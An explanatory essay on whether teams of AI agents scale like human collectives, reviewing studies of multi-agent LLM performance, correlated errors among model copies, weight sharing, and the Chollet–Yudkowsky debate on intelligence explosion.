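Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens for every configuration, so their experiment mostly tests the part-time arrangement. But the configurations were only loosely matched. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while three debating agents could take a total of 27. Single agents and centralized teams also had almost the same success rate, yet single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. If the teams used more, their losses are more striking and their gain on finance questions is less striking.

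Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures describe the extra work caused by failures along the way. The teams' final failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

The researchers also tried teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in decentralized teams and gained little beyond five in centralized ones. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns a team takes grows as roughly the 1.7th power of its size, so doubling the team more than triples the turns. They conclude that a fixed budget leaves too little for each agent beyond three or four agents. This limit doesn't seem strict, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven in their own trial.

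### Does a good agent stop benefiting from a team?

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The general idea is plausible, because a team can improve little on an agent that already solves most tasks, while the coordination overhead remains.

The evidence for a threshold at 45% is weaker. It comes from an equation fitted to all 260 results, with a term for whether extra agents help less when the single agent is better. This term has a p-value of 0.004 if the results are treated as independent, but 0.105 after allowing for similarities between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues still call the effect their most robust finding because a related term remains significant after the correction. That term shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better, which would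 be true without any threshold. Kim and colleagues also calculate the 45% by dividing one estimate by another, and the first could easily be zero.

Some results on both sides of the threshold don't fit it. Decentralized teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and centralized teams did much worse than a single agent on typed computer commands, where it succeeded 34% of the time. The threshold fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but each of those scores comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. An agent that had a lucky run would look both capable and hard to beat, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern.

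Kim and colleagues then tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | One agent | Average of the four layouts | Best layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 42.5% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 41% | 48% |

The less successful models gained more from teams, as the threshold idea predicts. The table also offers a rare comparison between adding agents and using a better model. In the best layout, a team of three or four agents running Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as one agent running GPT-5.2, so two or three extra agents made up for a gap of 11 percentage points. This comparison favors teams, because we know which layout was best only from the results. An average Gemini 3 Flash team still did worse than a single GPT-5.2 agent. On PlanCraft, extra agents did not make up for a weaker model, because teams did worse than single agents in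 every layout.

Choosing the layout in advance is hard. The fitted equation picked the best layout for 87% of held-out configurations, but for all three newer models it picked the hybrid layout, which was not the best for any of them.

### Copies that give the same answer

The simplest machine collective is repeated sampling, in which one model attempts the same problem many times independently. Brown and colleagues found in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that more attempts raise accuracy at a measurable rate. Repeated sampling is now one of several ways to use more computing power on a problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists it with longer reasoning by one agent and teams whose members share results while they work.

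As in human groups, the benefit of extra attempts depends on whether one right answer is enough or the group has to combine its answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies Steiner's task types, which make this distinction, to teams of up to 30 agents, using 13 models.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a law for how quickly extra agents become redundant. They start from the effective-number formula for correlated crowds, but let the correlation change with the size of the team:

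rho = c × N^(−b).

Here c sets the level of the correlation and b sets how fast it falls as agents join. Putting this into the formula gives the effective number, N_eff, as a share of the team:

N_eff/N = 1 / (1 + c × (N − 1) × N^(−b)).

The value of b decides what happens in a large team:

- If b = 0, the correlation never falls, and the effective number can't exceed 1/c.
- If b is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but only as fast as N^b.
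- If b is 1 or more, the effective number grows in proportion to the team.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In one experiment, up to 30 copies solved arithmetic word problems from the GSM-Hard benchmark. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it saw the other copies' answers before revising, and in the self-correction condition, it saw only its own.

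For debate, Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated c = 0.57 and b = 0.014. With 30 agents, N^(−b) is 0.95, so N_eff/N is 1/(1 + 0.57 × 29 × 0.95), or about 0.06. The effective number is therefore 1.8. For self-correction, they estimated c = 0.34 and b = 0.252. For debating teams that mixed three models, also in the table, c was 0.35 and b was about zero. The last row extends the law to a size they didn't test.

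| Agents | Debate, one model | Self-correction, one model | Debate, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 2.8 |

By this measure, 30 debating copies counted as fewer than two agents. But these effective numbers measure how varied the answers are, not how much errors cancel. A team split evenly among four answers counts as four agents even if all four answers are wrong, and a team that unanimously gives the right answer counts as one.

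The self-correcting team's extra variety did little for its accuracy. A single agent solved about 10% of the problems. Self-correction with a vote added 18.2 percentage points and debate added 16.4, a gap of less than two points, even though the self-correcting team's effective number was three times as high. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured how much the agents were right and wrong on the same problems, all the conditions reached a hard ceiling.

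Bertalanič and Fortuna also included a placebo, in which agents revised their answers after seeing answers to unrelated problems. The variety of answers grew just as it did under self-correction. They conclude that much of the gain people credit to debate comes from agents reconsidering their answers. Debate and self-correction were similarly accurate, which supports this conclusion.

Copies can also agree without any communication. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the first answers of any two copies matched about 97% of the time. By the fitted law, 30 separate attempts were equivalent to only 1.07 independent ones. Repeated samples are uncorrelated only within a single question, although Bertalanič and Fortuna describe them as uncorrelated by construction. Across questions, the same ones are easy or misleading for every copy of a model, and this kind of correlation limits the benefit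 of a large vote.

Better models may make this worse. On the arithmetic problems, the ceiling for debating teams fell from about 1.8 with the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.3 with a 32-billion-parameter version. Some of the increased agreement must come from the larger model being right more often, but probably not all of it. Another model, Qwen3-8B, answered 87% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, and five debating copies agreed about 98% of the time. If their accuracy stayed near 87%, they must have shared most of their wrong answers too.

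Limiting each agent's contacts doesn't prevent agreement if the debate goes on for longer. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, each contact in each round removes about the same fraction of the remaining disagreement. The total effect therefore depends on the number of contacts per agent, k, multiplied by the number of rounds, so two contacts for three rounds should have about the same effect as one contact for six. The experiments roughly confirmed this, especially where agents already largely agreed. A sparse network delays agreement, as it did in the simulations of people searching for solutions, but enough rounds can undo the benefit of that delay.

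The law predicts well within the range tested. Bertalanič and Fortuna used teams of two, three and five to predict the efficiency of teams of seven to 30, with average errors of 5% to 12%, depending on the model. For two of the three model families, assuming a constant correlation did nearly as well, so the ordinary effective-number formula explains most of the pattern. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest models. The tasks were questions with short answers, and the figures don't apply to teams whose members do different parts of a job.

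### Do different models make different mistakes?

A *homogeneous* team runs one model with the same instructions, while a *heterogeneous* team mixes models or roles. Mixing three model families increased the variety of debating teams' answers on GSM-Hard by about half, but the agents in the mixed teams were still far from independent. Bertalanič and Fortuna's estimates imply that any number of agents from these three families would provide at most the variety of about 1.9 independent agents on the difficult multiple-choice questions, and about 1.8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

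The GPQA result is useful evidence that models share errors. Models working alone scored at most about 30% on GPQA, so shared correct answers can't explain much of their agreement. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families in every combination tested, so choosing models from different developers helps somewhat.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, make a stronger case for mixing. They tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters each. In some teams, each agent also had a different role, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. These are the results for voting.

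| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best score at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different roles | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and roles | 2 | 76.9% |

Roles alone added almost nothing to the best score, different models added six percentage points, and the two together added more than eleven. Homogeneous teams stopped improving at about four agents and heterogeneous teams at about eight.

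The claim that two varied agents can replace 16 identical ones needs care, because two voters who disagree have no majority. If the team then picks one of their answers at random, it is right whenever both agents are right and half the time when only one is, so its accuracy is exactly the average of theirs, however different their errors are. The two-agent result must therefore come from something other than errors cancelling out, such as roles that made each agent better or a tie-breaking rule that favoured the better agent.

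The score for larger mixed teams is better evidence that variety helps, because their members' errors can cancel. But the 65.5% is an average across three models, each run in homogeneous teams. A mixed team can beat that average and still do worse than a team that runs only the best of the three models.

Kim and colleagues used a harder standard, comparing mixed teams with teams made up only of the stronger model. On web research, centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than those single-model teams, and decentralized ones scored 2 points higher. Most of the mixed teams paired a strong model with a weaker one from the same developer, so their members differed more in ability than in approach. The results show that adding weaker agents can hurt performance, but they provide little evidence about combining equally good models that make different mistakes.

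It isn't clear which position in a team needs the better model. With models from each of three developers, a weak orchestrator directing strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator directing weak workers. This suggests that a central agent doesn't need to be the most capable if it mainly passes work on. But the differences were only two to five percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

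### Is there a best number of agents?

If agents take turns in a single conversation, adding more of them can eventually make the team perform worse. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, ran teams of one to eight agents that all used the same model but had different personalities and expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and each could read everything said before. As agents were added, teams using models with 70 or 72 billion parameters often improved at first and then got worse, while teams using models with seven or eight billion got worse as soon as other agents joined the first.

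Li and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations explained the result by padding every conversation to the same length. The same rise and fall appeared. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy in abstract algebra was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Each test had only 17 questions, asked three times each, so these scores represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. A difference of at most six answers is too small to locate the best team size. The steady decline of the smaller models across all the subjects is more convincing.

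That decline seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that less successful agents gained more from teams. The two results are compatible if agents must be good enough to use what the others contribute but still have room to improve. Similarly, people's ability to learn from others determines whether they benefit from a large population.

A model that is good at a task may not be good at cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied collaboration in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. When the team grew from 10 to 20 agents, some models' performance broke down. Each agent had more possible actions and a more complicated situation to plan for, and models that cooperated poorly couldn't handle the added complexity.

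*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compared eight models on 25 simulated wildfire tasks and also found that models that do better elsewhere don't always make better teams. Teams using Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.6 got the best overall results, ahead of teams using larger models, such as ChatGPT-5.4, that do very well in coding and mathematics. The choice of model still affected results, but better organisation improved them by broadly similar proportions whichever model the team used.

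A shared store of results can help agents avoid the problems of one long conversation. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected up to eight copies of a model through such a store and tested them on 100 web-research questions. The average agent improved until the team had about five members, then levelled off. But the agents kept following different lines of search, so the combined answer kept improving up to eight agents with every method of combining answers that was tested. Each agent also did fewer searches, because it could use what the others had found.

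### A better model or more tokens?

In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent assigns searches to several subagents. A team with its Claude Opus 4 model as leader and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched one after another and failed.

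The developer measured this on a private test and did not give the team and the single agent equal budgets. *Parallel Subagents Unlock Research Scale*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's account, reports that a multi-agent system uses 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and a single agent four times as many. By those figures, the team used almost four times as many tokens as the single agent. The result is good evidence that a team can make use of a larger budget on a task that divides easily, but not that it would outperform a single agent on an equal budget.

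Anthropic attributes the system's success mainly to token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. That percentage depends on how widely the runs differed in tokens and in models, so we can't conclude that tokens matter four times as much as everything else.

According to the same summary, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results on Anthropic's measure more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. This doesn't show how many extra agents would match the upgrade, because four or ten times the budget might have been enough, and a larger budget for one agent isn't the same as more agents.

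### Hundreds and thousands of agents

Larger teams have recently done better than we might expect from the small-team studies. *Agensh* (2026) used up to 1,024 agents to reproduce complex software. Every team used the same model and tools and had six hours. Across five projects, going from one agent to 128 raised the average score by 9.47 percentage points, or 49%, which implies a rise from about 19% to 29%. The largest teams were tested only on Pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

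| Agents | Tests passed on Pandoc | Average gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | |
| 128 | 50.9% | 2.4 percentage points |
| 1,024 | 55.1% | 1.4 percentage points |

Adding agents helped less as the team grew, but the team kept improving far beyond the five or ten agents at which other teams peaked. The time limit favours large teams, because 128 agents can work 768 agent-hours in six hours. A single agent would need 32 days to work that many hours, and *Agensh* reports no such run. The experiment therefore tests whether more agents help when time is short, not whether they use computing power better than one agent would.

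*Avalon-M1* reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's capabilities and risks. Teams of one to 100 agents worked on 24-hour tasks, and larger teams scored higher, with diminishing returns. This suggests that large teams can still help a model near the current frontier, although this is again a developer's own measurement.

Some teams gain nothing from adding agents. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) increased teams of GPT-4.1-mini agents from 8 to 64 members, and their quality score went from 0.954 to 0.949. Growing from 64 to 256 made no significant difference either. The score started above 0.95, so there was little left to improve. Adding agents also added little work. Going from 8 agents to 64 raised the cost by only 11.8%, so the average agent used about a seventh as many tokens, and in teams of 256 about 45% of the agents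 chose to stay idle. If network size counts only the agents that contribute, these teams grew much less than their headcount.

Diminishing returns therefore seem to hold from three agents to a thousand, but the finding that teams stop improving at four or eight does not. Those early peaks appear mostly when agents share one budget, talk in one conversation or answer the same short question. Rebuilding a large program gives many agents different things to do, and each agent adds its own computing power. None of these large experiments also varied the model, so they can't show how many agents a better model would replace.

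The largest reported team had about ten thousand agents running at once. According to *Avalon-M1*, it produced OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the model and the people directing the agents.

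## How human and machine collectives differ

An organisation can run ten thousand copies of an AI model once it has one trained model and enough computers, but to assemble ten thousand mathematicians it has to find people who have each spent about twenty years learning. The formulas for pooling, search and teamwork apply to both groups, but most of the quantities in them differ between people and copies.

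Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, traces many of these differences to hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he explains that many digital computers can run exactly the same model. A model's knowledge is stored in its *weights*, or parameters, so it survives as long as someone keeps a record of them. Hinton calls this *immortal* computation. Brains need far less energy, but their computation is *mortal* because a brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own cells and dies with them.

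An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that even if developers train only one AGI, they will have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they find. People can't be copied, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that every newborn has to start from scratch.

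Copies of a model have limits too. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi point out in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the most advanced language models are extremely expensive to train, so developers update them only at long intervals. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that models tend to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. If so, every copy of a model is weak in the same situations.

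The table compares people with copies of one model. Entries marked as conjecture follow from an argument but lack a direct measurement.

| Factor | People | Copies of one AI model | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of capability | Similar brains, but different talents and training | None at first; later differences come from chance, instructions and context | Yudkowsky on brains; Ngo on copies |
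| Adding a node | Takes years of upbringing and education | Takes little time once the model exists, but needs costly hardware and energy | Yudkowsky on people; Hinton on copies |
| Communication | Slow, and loses much of what the speaker knows | Mostly text today; much faster direct exchange is conjecture | Yudkowsky on speech; Ngo on faster exchange |
| Independence of errors | Partial, because people share teachers and evidence | Probably lower than among people (conjecture) | Farrell and colleagues on shared weak spots |
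| Memory | People learn as they work, but what is only in a brain dies with it | Weights can last indefinitely but seldom change in use; working context is temporary | Hinton on both; Farrell and Shalizi on updates |
| Keeping what one node has learned | Teaching, writing and institutions | Saved text, new instructions and shared weight changes | Farrell and colleagues on people; Hinton on weights |

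Because models are cheap to copy, the case for spending on capability rather than size gets stronger as a machine collective grows, unless the better model costs much more to run. In the earlier example, where each node succeeds 20% of the time, improving every node by one percentage point was worth as much as adding one node to a group of 20. In a group of 10,000, it is worth as much as adding 500. In a human collective, the cost of that improvement rises just as fast, because 10,000 people need 500 times as much training as 20. A developer has to improve a model only once, however many copies will run.

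In a group of identical copies, no member starts out weaker than the rest, which helps on conjunctive tasks, where the weakest member sets the limit. But the group also has no member with unusually good judgment whom the others could find and follow.

### How copies share what they learn

Hinton's main argument is that copies can use each other's experience without having to teach each other. Suppose N copies start with the same weights, w, and each sees different data. Copy i works out a change, Δᵢ, that would reduce its errors on its own data. Every copy then adopts the average of these changes:

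new w = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N.

The copies are now identical again, and each has learned from data it never saw. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each weight according to how much that weight affects the error. If the copies see equally many examples and take one such step, averaging their weights gives exactly the model that would result from one step on all the examples. A thousand copies that each read 100 documents therefore learn the same thing in that step as one model that reads 100,000. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

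The method works because each weight has the same function in every copy. Brains don't match part by part, so a person can't absorb a friend's knowledge of French by adopting the changes in the friend's brain. The friend has to speak and explain, and the learner has to practise until their brain produces similar results.

Copies can also exchange far more information than people can. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. Linguists have estimated that speech conveys about 40 bits a second, and at that rate a trillion bits would take about 800 years. The comparison exaggerates the practical difference, because many of those bits may carry little useful information, while one spoken sentence is enough to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved.

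Averaging also dilutes information that only one copy has encountered. If one copy in a thousand comes across a fact, the shared weights move only a thousandth as far towards it as that copy's own weights would have. The copies may need to encounter the fact many times, or take larger training steps, before they can all reproduce it.

If copies learn separately for too long, averaging their weights can fail altogether. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the correct result is four times the input. One copy has learned the weights 1 and 4, and another has learned 4 and 1. Both copies give the correct result, but averaging each weight gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply the input by 6.25.

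When averaging works, a larger group makes each of its members more capable. In Henrich's model of inventions, averaging would connect everyone and make learning almost certain. The average member of the isolated group of 100 Geniuses would then have nearly all of the thousand possible inventions, instead of 182. Capability and size are therefore even harder to separate in a machine collective that uses averaging than in a human one.

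### What working agents share today

Developers already use weight sharing in training, where many processors run copies of a model on different data and combine the resulting changes to the weights. Once they release a frontier model, its weights usually stay fixed until the next version. If one agent then finds a fault in a software library, the other copies won't have that information unless somebody gives it to them.

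The agents can pass on a lesson through messages or a shared store of results, as some of the experimental teams did. Developers can also quickly change the hidden instructions that a model reads before each conversation, as Farrell and Shalizi note. Both methods give the agents new text to read without changing the model itself. The agents read and write much faster than people, but a lesson still has to fit into words, and each copy has to use those words correctly.

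Agents can also pass on their working context by copying themselves. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that split into several versions, give each a subtask and combine the results. A version that starts with its parent's full context needs no briefing, which saves coordination work that human teams can't avoid. However, each version then learns separately, and the versions usually combine what they have learned by exchanging text.

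A developer can also train the next model on records of what earlier agents did. All copies of the new model then benefit, but only after a delay, and somebody has to decide which records are worth learning from. Continuous weight sharing among thousands of agents while they work remains a conjecture about future systems.

### Why shared learning means shared mistakes

Averaging can spread mistakes to every copy, just as it spreads lessons. If one copy learns something false, averaging dilutes the error, but if most copies learn the same error from misleading data, averaging spreads it to all of them. No copy then retains the correct view, whereas a stubborn member of a human group might.

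Suppose the errors of 100 people have a correlation of 0.1 and those of 100 copies of a model have a correlation of 0.9. By the formula for correlated errors, the copies' average is as accurate as the people's only if each copy's typical error is no more than about 35% of a person's. These correlations are illustrative. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that copies of small models agree on most answers, but they didn't test people on the same questions.

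A developer could preserve variety by letting groups of copies learn separately, as Derex and Boyd did with groups of people. But the longer the groups stay apart, the more likely it is that averaging their weights will fail. A comment under Ngo's essay ranks how closely two AIs can be related, from exact copies, to networks with a common ancestor in training, to networks with different designs. The weights of closely related networks are easiest to average, but distantly related networks are more likely to make different mistakes. A collective could share weights among close copies and use more distant networks to check their work.

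### Is intelligence in the brain or in civilization?

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, published an essay against the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid cycle of improvement started by an AI slightly better than people at designing AI. Chollet argued that human intelligence is mostly outside the individual, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".

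To support this, he claimed that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. In his view, civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that AI, working alone, will be no more able than a single human to build something greater than itself.

Yudkowsky answers that the argument from isolated children doesn't show where the intelligence is. The visual cortex also develops badly without light, although much of its design is genetic. Children could be expected to see light and grow up among people, so natural selection did not favor brains that could develop without either. This is a good reply to that argument, but it doesn't establish how much of an adult's ability comes from culture.

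Yudkowsky argues that even exceptional people differ too little from everyone else to show what is possible for a mind. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and each person had a 50% chance of having each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Evolution could hardly favour such a rare combination, so complex abilities are nearly universal in a species. Einstein therefore had much the same mental equipment as everyone else, and his life is poor evidence of what a machine with a much larger or faster mind could do.

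Yudkowsky says that Chollet's arguments would also apply to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees too depend on their surroundings, and the smartest of them can't build a rocket, yet humans reached the Moon. This is convincing evidence that differences between brains can determine whether a species builds a civilization, but it doesn't show how far one superior mind would get without a civilization. Herrmann's tests of toddlers and apes suggest that the main advantage of human brains may be that they let us join a collective.

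A single system can sometimes go far beyond civilization's combined effort. People spent centuries building up knowledge of Go, and in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself, without studying human games. But every game of Go has a clear winner, so the program could learn reliably from its own games without outside help, whereas a medical researcher has to wait for patients to respond.

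AlphaGo Zero wasn't much like an individual mind. Its developer, DeepMind, reported 4.9 million practice games in three days, or about 19 a second. Many games had to run at once, and all of them improved the same weights. The program is therefore at least as good an example of shared learning as of individual ability.

Yudkowsky cites Kasparov's chess win against the World as evidence that human groups scale badly, because one brain beat thousands. He blames this poor scaling on the low bandwidth of speech. That may be one cause, but the game doesn't show how well thousands of brains can work together, since a small core did much of the World's analysis.

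### How much would the bottlenecks hold back?

Chollet and Yudkowsky agree that recent scientific progress has been roughly steady despite much greater effort. Chollet explains in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet* that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky mostly blames human bureaucracies and wouldn't expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble.

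If researchers lose much of their effort to bureaucracy and duplicated work, machine copies that share knowledge well could do much better. But the copies would face the same obstacles as people if the remaining problems are harder or if experiments take a fixed time. As with Jones's model of research, we can't determine from growth figures alone which of the two explanations is right.

Yudkowsky offers a rough number. He suggests that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. If a share u of the work doesn't speed up at all and the rest becomes S times faster, the total speed-up is

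1 / [u + (1 − u)/S].

If researchers think 1,000 times faster (S = 1,000), a fiftyfold speed-up in progress requires the share of time that doesn't speed up (u) to be just under 2%. If experiments, chip manufacturing and other delays made up 20% of the time, progress would speed up at most fivefold, however fast the researchers thought. The disagreement is largely about the size of u and whether a clever enough system could reduce it. Yudkowsky expects smart agents to find ways around bottlenecks, while Chollet expects new ones to keep appearing.

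Part of the dispute is about words. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from *techne*, a more general ability to solve problems with means such as technological artefacts. Chollet is right that people owe most of their techne to civilization. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI that had copied humanity's tools and knowledge would still need the rest of civilization to make further progress.

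### One larger mind or many copies?

Ngo writes that the threat to chimpanzees came from millions of humans who built up a culture and together became much more intelligent, rather than from one human clever enough to take over the world. He expects something similar with AI, a *collective AGI* made up of many AIs that work together much as people do. Its members may start out identical, but each is generally intelligent, so any of them can take on different roles. His *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) treats copying, cultural learning among AIs and improvements to their own training as possible routes to superintelligence.

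Ngo argues that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because training or evolution shapes the parts of a single mind to fit each other. The members of a collective are more loosely connected, but they can change those connections more easily. For example, a group can quickly adopt a better way of debating, but a person can't redesign their own brain.

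The claim about the larger brain is plausible but untested in people. Researchers can test the equivalent for AI by comparing a larger model with two copies of a smaller one at the same total cost. Kim and colleagues ran similar experiments, in which teams beat a single agent on some tasks and lost on others. A commenter on Ngo's essay also questions whether a single AI would be so hard to redesign, since many of the reasons brains are hard to modify don't apply to software.

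Training a collective can discourage its members from learning new skills, a problem that training one agent avoids. Ngo cites Sunehag and colleagues (2017), who found that an agent learning a new skill can at first get in its teammates' way, which lowers the whole team's reward and teaches the agent to stop trying. To keep what one copy has learned, a developer therefore has to know which copy deserves credit for the team's results.

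It can even be unclear how many members a machine collective has. The same commenter suggests cutting every cable between two sets of computers and checking whether both sides still pursue goals. Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether we call a system one agent or a hundred if it acts coherently towards a goal. He may be right about predicting danger, but the number matters for measuring the value of size, because we can't calculate an exchange rate without knowing N.

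### Will the next gains come from societies of agents?

In an essay in *Science*, Evans and colleagues argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, such as larger primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, didn't understand what the accounting system did for the economy as a whole. Evans and colleagues expect people and AI agents to form the next such unit, and they reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself without limit. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. In these institutions, roles with clear rules would matter more than who fills them, as in a courtroom.

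The history supports part of this. Writing and bureaucracy let societies do things that no single scribe could do. But the primate example fits badly with the claim that better individual brains didn't drive these leaps, because the social brain hypothesis cited for it links larger groups to larger brains. More capable individuals and larger groups probably developed together.

Their other evidence is earlier work in which Evans and other researchers found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out something like a conversation, with different perspectives questioning and correcting each other. Encouraging this made the models more accurate on hard problems. The finding suggests that debate is a good way to reason, but all the perspectives come from one running model, so the network size, N, is 1. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, it may need fewer other agents.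 Bertalanič and Fortuna's finding that self-correction did about as well as debate is consistent with this.

The network scientist Petter Holme admires Evans's work but finds the argument hollow. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he points out that groups can also make their members less intelligent. Human collective intelligence may have produced the knowledge we fed into AI, but from now on the good and bad effects of groups might cancel out. He cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well.

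Holme presents a wall only as a possibility, and his example doesn't show that progress has reached one, because diminishing returns still add something. His stronger objection is that AI agents may develop in ways that make human society a poor guide to them. The differences in copying, memory and weight sharing are already reasons to be careful with the analogy. Holme also distrusts promises from people with vested interests. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all list a Google research team among their affiliations, which is a reason to want independent tests of their prediction.

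Perfectly obedient agents wouldn't solve every coordination problem either. If six layers of managers each pass on 90% of an instruction correctly, only 53% of it reaches the bottom. Farrell and Shalizi quote the policy adviser Dean Ball, who expects AI to let a chief executive direct millions of agents without such losses. They reply that much of an organisation's work consists of people at every level adjusting to one another and choosing between goals that can't be measured on a common scale, and clearer orders wouldn't remove the need for those choices.

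### Does a copy count as a member?

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are a cultural and social technology, like writing, print or markets, which lets people use what others have learned. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application in effect draws on thousands of earlier applicants. The models summarise and reorganise that knowledge, while people observe a changing world, revise their theories and set new goals. This account conflicts with both the single-mind picture and much of the talk about societies of agents.

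On this view, adding copies of a model is like printing more copies of a book. More people can use the knowledge, but the collective has no new contributor, and N counts only the people. In their 2026 essay, Evans and colleagues count the agents too. James Evans co-wrote both papers, and they overlap. The 2025 paper also proposes "society-like" groups of models that debate each other, and the 2026 essay also describes models as containing the results of human culture. The papers differ on whether an AI agent can be a member of the collective or only a way for the human members to communicate.

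The cultural-technology view is stronger for models that only learn to reproduce human text than for systems that also learn from the results of their own attempts. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and Evans and colleagues describe models that develop new habits of reasoning when training rewards only correct answers. If OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, its agents contributed mathematics that nobody had written down before. But human researchers directed the agents, so the contribution came from a mixed group of people and machines.

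## What would show that one machine is more intelligent than one person

OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came from thousands of agents and the people directing them, so we can't use it to compare one machine with one person. To make that comparison, we first have to decide what counts as one machine.

### What counts as one machine

Whether one machine is more intelligent than one person can depend on what counts as one machine. People are easy to count because each has one body and one memory, but "one machine" can mean a single answer from a model, one instance that works on a problem for hours, one run in which an instance starts many sub-agents, or all the running copies of a model.

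Suppose an expert solves half of a set of hard problems, spending a day on each. A model's single answer is right 20% of the time. One instance can make three independent attempts in a day and tell when it has succeeded.

| What we call one machine | Attempts per problem | Chance of solving a given problem in a day |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 20% |
| One instance | 3 | 49% |
| One run with ten sub-agents making three attempts each | 30 | 99.9% |

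The model is the same in every row, but the single answer does much worse than the expert, the instance does almost as well, and the run does much better. A thousand instances working on different problems would solve about 490 a day, which is far more than one expert would solve but slightly fewer than the total of about 500 for a thousand experts.

A fair comparison needs the same network size on both sides. One instance with its own working context should be compared with one person, and a run with ten sub-agents with a team of people.

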